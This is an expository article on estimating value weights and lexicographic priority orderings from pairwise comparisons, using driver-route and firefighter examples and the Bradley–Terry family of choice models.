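# Learning value priority orderings from pairwise comparisons of options and trajectories

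## What is learned, and from what kind of comparison

Learning value priorities from pairwise comparisons means estimating how much weight someone, usually a person but sometimes an AI system, gives to considerations such as speed, safety or fairness, based on answers to questions like "which of these two is better?" People often struggle to say how much fairness matters to them compared with speed, but can say which of two concrete plans they prefer. A program collects many such answers and searches for the weights that best account for them. The statistics come largely from the psychology of choice, and much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward.

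*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example in which a driver chooses between two routes. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre and burns a lot of fuel. Route 2 follows the highway, takes slightly longer and burns much less. The driver cares about efficiency, defined as negative travel time, and sustainability, defined as negative fuel consumption, so scores closer to zero are better.

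| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. Route 1 scores 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and route 2, the highway, scores 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4, so the driver takes route 2. Route 1 is better on efficiency by 0.3, which counts as 0.6 after doubling, but route 2 is better on sustainability by 0.8.

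The table already illustrates most of the terms needed here. A *value* is a named consideration, here efficiency or sustainability, that an option can serve well or badly. An *alignment score* measures how well one option serves one value, such as the −1.8 for route 1 on efficiency. The *grounding* is the set of functions, one per value, that produce those scores in a particular domain. Grounding sustainability in noise or land use instead of fuel would give different scores for the same named value. *Value weights* set how much each value counts, here 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability. They are never negative, so a driver may be indifferent to a value but never wants less of it. Researchers usually scale the weights to sum to 1, here 2/3 and 1/3, which leaves every ranking of routes unchanged. The driver's *value system* is the resulting overall ranking of the options, ties allowed.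 It differs from the order of the values themselves (efficiency first, sustainability second), which would not have been enough to predict this driver's choice.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesize that a formula of this kind can reproduce the outcomes of people's deliberation closely enough to be useful to a machine. They don't assume that drivers actually perform the calculation.

A learning program has to run the example backwards. It knows the four scores and sees that the driver picked route 2, and it wants the weights. Let *r* be the number of times that efficiency outweighs sustainability. Route 2 has the higher total whenever 0.3*r* is less than 0.8, that is, whenever *r* is below about 2.67. So the answer rules out drivers who care three times as much about efficiency, and it leaves in play those with a ratio of 2, of 1 or of one half. Now suppose a second pair, in which one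 route is better by 0.4 on efficiency and worse by 0.6 on sustainability. A driver with *r* = 2 takes the faster one, which puts *r* above 1.5. Two answers have trapped the ratio between 1.5 and 2.67, and further pairs with other trade-offs would tighten the gap. (Real answers contain mistakes, so in practice a probability model such as Bradley–Terry replaces these hard cut-offs.)

### Routes as trajectories

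A route can be treated as a single item, like a dish on a menu, or as a series of decisions. When it is treated as a series of decisions, the *state* is the road segment the car is on, and the *action* is the choice of the next segment at the coming intersection. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to destination. A *reward* is a number attached to each state-action pair, such as the negative of the fuel the segment uses. Sustainability rewards of −0.5, −0.7 and −0.8 along a route add up to the route's alignment score of −2.0. Each value has its own reward function, and the value weights combine these into one overall reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. A driver who always takes the route with the best total to the same destination, from anywhere in town, is following a policy.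 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran their simulated drivers on an extract of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments, and added comfort as a third value.

### Two questions about one pair

In an *overall comparison*, a person judges which route is better, all things considered. A *single-value comparison* covers only one value, such as sustainability. The driver above would choose route 2 overall and for sustainability, but route 1 for efficiency.

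Single-value comparisons help estimate the grounding, because they show what people take a value to mean, while overall comparisons help estimate the weights. A program could learn a lot about safety from a thousand answers to "which of these is safer?" without learning how much safety matters to anybody. An overall answer on its own doesn't show which value led to the choice, since a driver who picks the highway may be saving fuel or may like the view.

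For routes, a clock and a fuel gauge can provide the alignment scores without anyone being asked. Other domains have no such instruments. In the second test case of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a simulated firefighter in a burning high-rise acts on two values. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. Evacuating the occupants serves proximity very well, but it may serve professionalism badly when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building, because it puts the firefighter's own life at risk. Someone has to say which of two courses of action is more professional before such judgments can be turned into numbers.

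Datasets in this line of work record judgments about each value separately from overall preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), which uses real data on people's choices between train trips, has one collection of pairs for each combination of person and value, and another for each person's overall preferences. Every entry holds two options and an answer: 1 if the first is better, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 if the person sees no difference. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to trajectories, but each entry records an overall judgment and one judgment per value for the same pair.

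### Why ask for comparisons at all

Another way to find out what people want is to watch what they do. A *demonstration* is an example of behaviour that the learner assumes to be good or optimal, and inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. However, good behaviour shows only which option came first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the case of a person who can do *a*, *b* or *c* and always does *a*. Any reward function that ranks *a* first fits this behaviour perfectly, including functions that rank *b* and *c* in the wrong order. If *a* is later unavailable, the program has no basis for choosing between *b* and *c*, whereas a single comparison of the two would show which one the person prefers.

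Each demonstration does carry a lot of information. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much different kinds of feedback narrow the set of reward functions that fit. A comparison of two trajectories contributes a single inequality on the weights, like the cut at 2.67 above. A demonstration contributes many, because at every step the person chose one action over all the others available. Demonstrations narrowed the set most with five queries of each kind, but comparisons narrowed it most in the ideal limit of unlimited feedback, because they can rank any trajectory against any other and not only the best against the rest. The five-query result is more relevant to a project with a budget, provided that people can demonstrate the task.

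The other alternative is to ask for a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a *rating* as a numerical or otherwise quantifiable judgment of one target, and uses a scale from 1 to 10. A rating seems to offer strictly more information than a comparison. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out that a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a comparison provides a single bit. The score can carry up to about 6.6 bits, and the comparison at most one, or less if the answer was predictable beforehand. (Allowing "no difference" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 1.6.) Two scores also provide the comparison, since anyone can check which is higher.

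People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers in each. Workers were randomly assigned to compare items or score them, and the researchers then turned the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. When workers judged how much of a box a circle filled, 6% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 17% of those derived from scores. The median time for that task was 98 seconds for workers who compared and 181 seconds for those who scored. Comparisons were faster in all seven experiments and less error-prone in six.

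It is less clear how far this carries over to values. Five of the seven tasks had a right answer, such as a person's age or the distance between two cities. The other two were matters of judgment, so "error" could only mean disagreement among the workers. Comparisons produced slightly less disagreement about the relevance of search results (31% against 35%) and slightly more about advertising tag-lines (44% against 42%). Questions about values are more like judging tag-lines than like the tasks with a right answer. Comparisons still saved time in both judgment tasks, so the evidence that they are quicker is stronger than the evidence that they are more accurate.

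Even the claim about speed depends on the alternative to comparison. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) had 20 people train simulated bodies to run, swim or do a backflip by judging video clips one to two seconds long. Each person spent half an hour rating single clips and half an hour comparing pairs, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and on the whole they found comparing more demanding. However, the ratings had only two classes, good and bad, and rating one clip this way is easier than watching two and choosing between them, especially when they look nearly the same. In the running task, where the clips often did, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Together with the crowdsourcing results, this suggests that comparisons are easier to give than fine-grained numbers but harder to give than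 good-or-bad ratings.

White and colleagues also note that a bare comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, and that a person who dislikes both options has no way to say so. Comparing every pair also takes more answers than rating each option. In the crowd study *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), judging ten paintings took ten answers with star ratings and 45 with pairwise comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes two-way choices as simple and undemanding, but describes learning from them as often needing many queries. It therefore also uses how long each choice took, which requires no extra effort from the person.

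Ratings have their own weakness because people may use the same scale differently. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, conclude that ratings and comparisons work best together. A few ratings sort a large pool roughly, and comparisons then order the good items, which ratings separate poorly. Starting with comparisons would waste many of them on pairs like the two worst candidates. But a comparison can provide information about items outside it. If A beats B, C beats D, and B then beats C, the last result also makes it more likely that A is better than D, although neither was in that comparison.

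Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a mixed format. For questions about a single value, answers are grades anywhere between 0 and 1 that show how much one trajectory beats another. Where people can't give such grades directly, the researchers propose having them rate both trajectories on a short scale and computing the grade from the two ratings.

### Where the task sits in value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the task of finding out what people value into three steps. *Identification* establishes which values are relevant in a given context. *Estimation* works out how each person prioritises them. *Aggregation* combines the individual priorities to represent a group. The paper's running example is a public consultation on COVID-19 rules, where freedom and safety conflict, and someone who generally puts freedom first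 may put safety first during the pandemic.

Comparisons of options are used mainly for estimation. Liscio and colleagues prefer to infer people's priorities from their choices and the reasons they give for them, because asking people directly how important each value is often produces incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what they do. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) takes this approach, combining participants' choices between competing alternatives with their written motivations. A pairwise comparison is a simple choice between two options, which makes it more concrete than a question about "fairness". But the two options are often as imaginary as a questionnaire's scenarios, so pairwise comparisons only partly avoid the problems with questionnaires.

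Papers use the term "value system" differently. Liscio and colleagues mean the ranking of the values themselves, which is better called a value priority ordering, whereas Holgado-Sánchez's group means the resulting ranking of options. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues point out that the three steps also leave out learning what a value means in a domain. That meaning is learned from single-value comparisons. Aggregation has its own literature, and one recent paper, *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), computes several agreements for different groups instead of one for the whole society.

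Work on estimation usually assumes that the values have already been identified, so the program receives a finished list. It also assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means, so one grounding can serve everybody. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that this agreement can fail, since some people understand fairness as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of the workload. They expect agreement in certain settings, such as medicine, where the profession has largely settled what autonomy and beneficence mean. People who agree on meanings may still weight the values differently, so two doctors who mean the same thing by autonomy may rank two treatment plans differently.

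## How weights on values differ from an ordering of values

"Efficiency has priority over sustainability" can mean at least three things. The first is that efficiency has the larger weight. The second is *lexicographic priority*, where the driver always takes the faster route and considers fuel only when two routes are equally fast. The name comes from the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. The third is that the driver chooses efficiency in most conflicts between the two values.

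The driver with weights 2 and 1 shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose this driver has to choose from five pairs of routes, each with a faster route and a greener one. Pair 1 is the original choice between the city centre and the highway.

| Pair | Faster route leads on efficiency by | The same lead, doubled | Greener route leads on sustainability by | Driver takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
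| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | greener |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | faster |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | greener |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | greener |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | faster |

Efficiency has the larger weight, but the driver favored sustainability in three of the five conflicts. Neither value has lexicographic priority, because a driver who put one strictly first would have favored it in all five. Which value "comes first" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to weight, how often the driver favored each value, or lexicographic priority.

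The count of wins is the least stable of the three because it depends on the road network as much as on the driver. Replacing pairs 3 and 4 with two pairs in which the greener route saves hardly any fuel would give efficiency four wins in five conflicts, even with the same driver.

### What one answer says about the order

The driver's choice of route 2 means only that 0.3*w*₁ is less than 0.8*w*₂, where *w*₁ is the weight on efficiency and *w*₂ the weight on sustainability. If the weights sum to 1, *w*₁ must be below 8/11, or about 0.73. It could still be above or below one half, so the choice doesn't determine which value has the larger weight.

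Choosing route 1 would have settled the order of the weights, because it requires an efficiency weight above 0.73, which puts efficiency first. With two values, an answer settles the order only when the person gives up a larger difference in scores on one value to get a smaller one on the other. The driver does this in pair 2, which puts *w*₁ above 0.6.

The same reasoning works for any number of values. For each value, subtract the rejected option's score from the chosen option's score and call the result *d*. If the person made no mistake, the answer means that

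*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*d*ₘ > 0.

The weights that make this sum zero form a plane through the origin (a line if there are two values, a hyperplane if there are more than three). Each answer rules out the weights on one side of such a plane. After many answers, the remaining weights form a region with flat sides, and every set of weights inside it fits all the answers.

When the weights on three values sum to 1, the possible weights fill a triangle, and each answer to a comparison rules out the part on one side of a straight line. The six possible orders of the values divide the triangle into six smaller ones that meet at the centre, where the weights are equal. If the chosen option scores higher under equal weights, it also scores higher under some nearby weights in each of the six smaller triangles. The answer then rules out no order, though it can still narrow the weights a great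 deal.

### The order of the weights depends on the units

Switching to a smaller unit of time could multiply every efficiency score by 10, so that the two routes score −18 and −21 on efficiency. To preserve the driver's choices, the program has to divide the efficiency weight by 10, from 2 to 0.2, while the sustainability weight stays at 1. The totals are still −5.6 and −5.4, and every choice between routes is the same, but sustainability now has the larger weight. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 doesn't prevent this reversal, because the weights still change from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/6 and 5/6.

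Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the formula needs careful interpretation because the order of the weights depends on both the person and the scales used to measure the values. Each of the three common ways to deal with this adds its own assumption.

One way to remove the arbitrary units is to score every value on a common scale. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) limits the preference between two states to a range from −1 (complete misalignment) to 1 (complete alignment) for every value, then takes an unweighted average over the values. This assumes that complete alignment with comfort is comparable to complete alignment with safety. Someone has to decide what counts as complete alignment with each value, and a generous standard for comfort has the same effect as a larger weight on comfort.

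Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also score actions from −1 to 1, with 0 for an action that doesn't affect the value. They consider it difficult to define the right way to combine several values, and don't fix one. Their method computes the protocols (rules of conduct, here for firefighters) that no other protocol beats on one value without doing worse on another. The fire department then picks from that list, so values can share a scale without anyone choosing weights in advance.

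Another remedy is to divide each score by its range or its maximum. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) does this when choosing rules for an airport border. One candidate rule, which requires all passengers to fill in a form, costs 5 and has a coverage score of 3 because it includes two narrower rules. A rule for local passengers only costs 2 and has a coverage score of 1. The method divides coverage by its maximum of 5 and cost by the available budget, and gives the two criteria equal weight. With a budget of 5, the narrow rule wins by 0.4 to 0.3. With a budget of 10, the general rule wins by 0.55 to 0.5. The authority could afford either rule in both cases and the weights stayed the same, so the ranking reversed only because the divisor changed.

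Dividing scores by their range across the available options has a similar weakness. The two original routes differ by 0.3 on efficiency and 0.8 on sustainability. Multiplying the driver's weights by those ranges gives 0.6 for efficiency and 0.8 for sustainability, so sustainability comes first. Suppose a third route scores −2.8 on efficiency and −1.5 on sustainability. This driver would never take it, but including it stretches the efficiency range to 1.0 and raises the rescaled weight to 2.0, so efficiency comes first again. The rescaled weights have a clear meaning, which is how much the step from the worst to the best available score counts, but they can change whenever the list of options changes.

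The last remedy is to report rates of exchange. This driver would give up one unit of efficiency to gain more than two units of sustainability, and that tradeoff can be restated in other units without changing its meaning. This assumes that the rate is constant along the whole scale, so that the tenth minute of delay matters as much as the first. A rate of exchange also doesn't rank the values, because whether time matters more than fuel depends on how much time and how much fuel are being compared. A published ranking of value weights therefore means little without the scales.

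### When weights can imitate a lexicographic ordering

Trading values off at a fixed rate seems wrong in some cases. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, give the example of a self-driving car, for which avoiding a collision is incomparably more important than obeying a traffic rule. No number of minor violations should count as much as a crash. A weighted sum always allows such trade-offs in principle, but under certain conditions the weights can be so unequal that the less important value never outweighs the more important one in any choice between the available options.

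A weighted sum ranks options exactly as a lexicographic rule does when the smallest step in the higher-priority value outweighs the largest possible difference in the lower one. Suppose that travel times come in steps of 0.1 and that no two routes differ by more than 3 on sustainability. If efficiency has more than 30 times the weight of sustainability, even the smallest advantage in travel time outweighs the largest advantage in sustainability, so sustainability matters only when the times are equal.

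*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for weighting whole-number scores. If there are *N* values and no score exceeds *M*, the value ranked *i*-th gets the weight (*M* + 1)^(*N* − *i*). With three values scored from 0 to 9, the weights are 100, 10 and 1, and the total is the three scores written side by side as a three-digit number. Two totals are compared by their first digits, moving to the next digit only if there is a tie. The weights grow quickly, though, and seven values scored from 0 to 100 need a top weight of about a trillion.

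Much smaller weights may do when the options are few. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, prove that in any decision problem with finitely many states and actions, some set of positive weights makes the lexicographically best policy optimal. Their example has four actions with scores on three values, and the third value comes first, then the first, then the second:

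| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Total with weights 10, 1, 100 | Total with weights 3, 1, 4 | Total with equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| *a*₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| *a*₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 | 10 |
| *a*₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 | 8 |

The rows are in lexicographic order, and weights of 3, 1 and 4 reproduce that order as fully as weights of 10, 1 and 100. Equal weights pick the same winner but rank the second action last. Someone who saw only the winning action could not tell whether the person put the third value strictly first or cared about all three equally. Comparisons among the lower-ranked actions would rule out equal weights. But no finite set of comparisons can distinguish a person with lexicographic priorities from one with very unequal weights, because some set of weights will always fit the answers.

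A weighted sum cannot imitate a lexicographic rule when scores can vary continuously. Suppose the weights on time and sustainability are 1,000 to 1, and one route is faster by 0.0005 but worse on sustainability by 1. The weighted sum favours the greener route (0.5 against 1), while the lexicographic rule favours the faster one. A larger ratio fixes that pair but fails on another with a still smaller difference in time. Penlington and colleagues note that the threshold ratio depends on the pair, and that in general no finite threshold works for all pairs.

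More elaborate formulas have the same problem. Razzaq and colleagues prove that no function that gives each option a single real number can represent a lexicographic order over continuous scores. In the classic argument, routes are ranked by travel time first and greenness second. For each possible travel time, take two routes, one greener than the other. The function must give them different numbers, with a gap between them. The gaps for different travel times can't overlap, because a faster route must always get a higher number. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as travel times. This is impossible because fractions can be listed one by one, while a continuous scale has too many points to list that way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) therefore replaces the single reward with a list of utilities compared in order of priority, and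 identifies a condition on preferences that makes such a list necessary.

A strict lexicographic rule has a practical defect on continuous scales. Two routes almost never take exactly the same time, so the program almost never compares them on fuel. The usual fix is to allow a tolerance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps every policy whose score on the top value is within a set margin of the best, then compares the remaining policies on the next value, and so on.

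This works well with two values, but Razzaq and colleagues show that it can go badly wrong with three. Suppose lower scores are better, and plan L scores 0, 5 and 1 on three values, listed from most to least important, while plan B scores 0.05, 2 and 100. L wins under a strict lexicographic ordering. A tolerance of 0.1 on the first value keeps both plans. B is then best on the second value, and a tolerance of 1 there eliminates L. This leaves B, which scores 100 on the third value, where L scores 1. B would be chosen however high its third score was, so a small tolerance on the most important value can lead to an arbitrarily large loss on the least important one.

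### Ordered values in the choice of norms and the design of agents

Many researchers start from an ordering of values and ask what should follow from it. Much of this work concerns *norms*, rules that permit, require or forbid an action. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) have the decision-maker state only which values take priority and which norms promote which values, because numerical degrees of promotion are hard to establish and prone to bias.

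Their example is again an airport border, now with seven candidate norms. One lets everybody cross freely and promotes free movement. The other six, such as a passport check, a security check and a customs form, promote safety, and each is incompatible with free crossing. Suppose free movement ranks above safety. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had turned such rankings into numbers by giving each value a weight one greater than the sum of the weights below it, so free movement gets 2 and safety gets 1. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also used numbers in a later method that accounted for how strongly each norm promotes a value. But with weights of 2 and 1, a passport check, a security check and a customs form together score 3, more than the 2 for free crossing, even though safety is the lower-ranked value.

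The failure comes from the recipe for whole-number scores, which sets each weight to one more than the sum of all lower weights. The resulting weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are right when each value scores either 0 or 1, but here safety can score once for every norm that promotes it. Serramia and colleagues instead give each norm a weight one more than the total weight of all lower-ranked norms. Free crossing gets 7 and each of the six safety norms gets 1, so free crossing is chosen. They prove that weights built this way always reproduce their lexicographic ranking of norm sets. If safety ranks first, the chosen norms are instead one check of travel documents, the security check and the customs form. The same norms are chosen if the two values rank equally, so an observer who saw them in force could not tell which of these two rankings produced them.

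*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) applies a similar idea to plans. It sorts values into priority levels, and one version of its rule counts how many values each plan satisfies at the top level before moving to the next level.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues convert an ordering of values into weights so that an ordinary reinforcement learning program, which needs a single reward, will follow it. Their algorithm first computes the policies that are best for some set of positive weights. It then picks the policy that ranks first lexicographically under the ordering, and finally searches for the smallest weights that put this policy ahead of all the others. Each rival policy adds one linear inequality, as each answer does when a program learns weights from comparisons. In a synthetic test with seven values and about 820,000 states, the first step took nearly five hours and the other two took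 a few thousandths of a second each. Changing the order of the values requires repeating only the last two steps. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports that the agent's behaviour changes with the ordering.

The 2023 paper's main example is a simulated car that should put safety first, then comfort, then achievement, which means reaching its destination. The algorithm returned weights of 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for achievement, the reverse of the intended order. The car still behaves as intended, reaching its destination without hitting a pedestrian or a bumpy patch, because the penalty for hitting either is 10 points and the penalty for a step of delay is only 1. Weights of 100, 10 and 1, which match the intended order, would produce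 the same driving, since the chosen policy incurs no safety or comfort penalties for larger weights to magnify.

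## The Bradley–Terry model and related models of choice

So far, we have assumed that the driver never makes a mistake, so each answer rules out every set of weights on the wrong side of a line. But the two original routes have totals of −5.6 and −5.4, close enough that the same driver could take the highway on Monday and the city centre on Tuesday. No set of weights would then fit both answers. The Bradley–Terry model instead gives each answer a probability. The driver chooses the better option with probability near 1/2 when the two are almost equal, and near 1 when it is much better.

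In its basic form every option has one score, *u*, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*x* over *y*) = *σ*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *σ* is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the difference is zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also writes the model in terms of *strengths*. An option's strength is e^*u*, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An option three times as strong as another beats it with probability 3/4.

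To bring in value weights, replace each score with the weighted sum of the option's alignment scores. If *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ are the differences between *x* and *y* on each value, then

P(*x* over *y*) = *σ*(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*d*ₘ).

The highway is 0.3 worse than the city centre on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability. With weights of 2 and 1, the weighted sum of these differences is 0.2, and *σ*(0.2) is about 0.55, so this driver prefers the highway but takes it only about 55 times in 100. Rescaling the weights now changes this probability, and weights of 20 and 10 would raise it to 0.88. The size of the weights therefore also reflects how consistent the driver's answers are.

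Scoring 50 routes separately takes 49 numbers (only differences count, so one score can be set to zero), and those numbers can't be used to predict choices involving a 51st route. The weighted form needs only one number per value and covers any route with known alignment scores. But it gives two routes with identical alignment scores even odds of being chosen, even if everybody prefers one for its sea view. Fang and colleagues describe a combined version that adds a separate score for each option to the weighted sum.

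In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used paired comparisons to measure what he called social values, by asking students which of two crimes was more serious. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula above in 1929 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952.

### Where the formula comes from

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments that lead to the formula. Two of them matter most for choices between options.

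One derivation of the Bradley–Terry model starts from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the ratio between the chances of choosing *x* and *y* is the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose a driver takes route A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. If roadworks close C, the axiom keeps A and B at 5 to 3, so their shares become 62.5% and 37.5%. Let each route's strength be its share when all the routes are open. Its chance of being chosen from any smaller set is then its strength divided by the total strength of that set. For a set of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation also requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, because a ratio with zero in it gives no information.

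The statistician I. J. Good had reached the same result in 1955 by assuming that odds multiply, a premise that involves only pairwise choices. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A beats C with odds of 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the log odds can add up for every triple only if each option has a score and the log odds for each pair equal the difference between the two scores. Good's premise is easier to check than Luce's when the data consist only of pairs.

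The other main derivation uses a *random utility* model, in which an option's appeal at the moment of choice is its score plus a random error, and the person picks the option that appeals more. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the errors are independent and all follow the same *Gumbel* distribution, for which the chance of an error below *z* is exp(−e^(−*z*)).

The proof can be understood as a race between two waiting times. If an option's appeal is *u* plus Gumbel noise, then e^(−appeal) has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at random at a constant rate of e^*u*. This quantity falls as appeal rises, so the option with the greater appeal has the shorter wait. If the two waits are independent, the probability that *x*'s ends first is *x*'s share of the combined rate, e^*u*(*x*) / (e^*u*(*x*) + e^*u*(*y*)).

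Thompson and Singh offered a reason in 1967 why errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. They suggested that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the strongest stimulus determines the sensation, the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, such as the Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry. If the average determines it, the errors are normal, which gives Thurstone's model. Nobody observes these stimuli when a driver weighs fuel against time, so this explains why the formula might hold but isn't evidence that it does.

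The choice between the logistic and normal distributions usually makes little difference. Case V, the simplest version of Thurstone's model, gives all options equally spread, uncorrelated normal errors. With the overall spread matched to the logistic, it gives the highway a chance of 0.54 instead of 0.55. The models differ substantially only when one option scores much higher than the other. When the scores differ by 8, the worse option wins about once in 3,000 choices under Bradley–Terry and about once in 190,000 under the normal model, so a single mistake on an easy question distorts a normal fit more. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites the logistic distribution's heavier tails and its convenience as reasons it is usually preferred.

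A program can also learn the curve from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve, which can take any shape that never decreases. This improved predictions in experiments on football, baseball and tennis results. However, after the first round the program may settle on scores that are not the best available. The ordinary fit avoids this problem because its likelihood has a single peak.

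### When two options are alike

The standard objection to Luce's axiom is that it gives implausible probabilities when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is otherwise identical to the red one. The axiom keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third. But adding a bus that differs only in color shouldn't make the commuter less likely to drive, so a more plausible split is one half for the car and one quarter for each bus.

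Pairwise questions have no third option, so the paradox does not affect them directly. It matters when a program uses weights learned from pairs to predict choices among three or more options. Luce expected trouble with complex choices, in which people first pick a category, such as "bus", and then an item within it.

Similarity between options also causes a problem within pairs. If two routes are nearly identical but one burns slightly less fuel, almost everybody who notices will pick the greener one. The difference in their totals is tiny, though, so Bradley–Terry puts the probability of that choice barely above one half. This happens because the model assumes that the errors in judging the two routes are independent. In fact, a driver who misjudges the traffic on one route will misjudge it on the other too, and the shared error cancels out of the comparison.

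Thurstone's general model allows for this by dividing the difference in scores by the standard deviation of the difference in errors, which shrinks as the errors become more correlated. Suppose two options differ by 0.1 and each has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The better one wins 53% of the time if the errors are independent and 76% of the time if their correlation is 0.99. Ameli and colleagues add such correlations to the Bradley–Terry model too. This adds many parameters, 55 for ten options, and they reduce the number by assuming that a few common factors produce the correlations.

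### Rankings and ties

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the formula to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of the rest, and so on, with chances proportional to strength. A ranking of *n* options therefore counts as *n* − 1 choices. If the driver also ranks the route from the previous section that scored −2.8 and −1.5, for a total of −7.1, the chance of putting the highway first is 0.50. The chance of then putting the city centre ahead of this third route is 0.82, so the full order has a probability of about 0.41. The model depends on Luce's axiom, so the bus problem fully applies to it.

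Many questionnaires also allow "no difference" as an answer. The simplest treatment counts it as half a win for each option. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that this breaks the model's assumption that every comparison has one winner, but often works well if only the strengths matter.

Davidson's model of 1970 makes the tie a third outcome. If the two strengths are *a* and *b*, the chances of a win for the first, a win for the second and a tie are in the proportions

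*a* : *b* : *ν*√(*ab*),

where *ν* measures how readily people declare a tie. With *ν* = 1, the driver chooses the highway 37% of the time and the city centre 30% of the time, and sees no difference 33% of the time. Among the answers that do name a winner, the highway still gets 55%. For a pair of routes 4 points apart, ties fall to 12%. An older alternative by Rao and Kupper assumes that people report a tie whenever the perceived difference is below some threshold.

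Both models assume that the same number describes every pair's tendency to tie. Ameli and colleagues found that this assumption failed on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots. The models' errors on ties exceeded 10%, and letting the tendency vary from pair to pair cut them about a hundredfold. The tendency may well vary for value dilemmas too, since the options in some pairs look alike and those in others are hard to choose between.

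### Fitting the weights

To estimate the weights, a program looks for those that make the recorded answers most probable. Let *d* be the list of differences for one answer, chosen option minus rejected option, and *w*·*d* their weighted sum. If the answers are independent once the weights are known, the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, is

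*L*(*w*) = Σ log *σ*(*w*·*d*).

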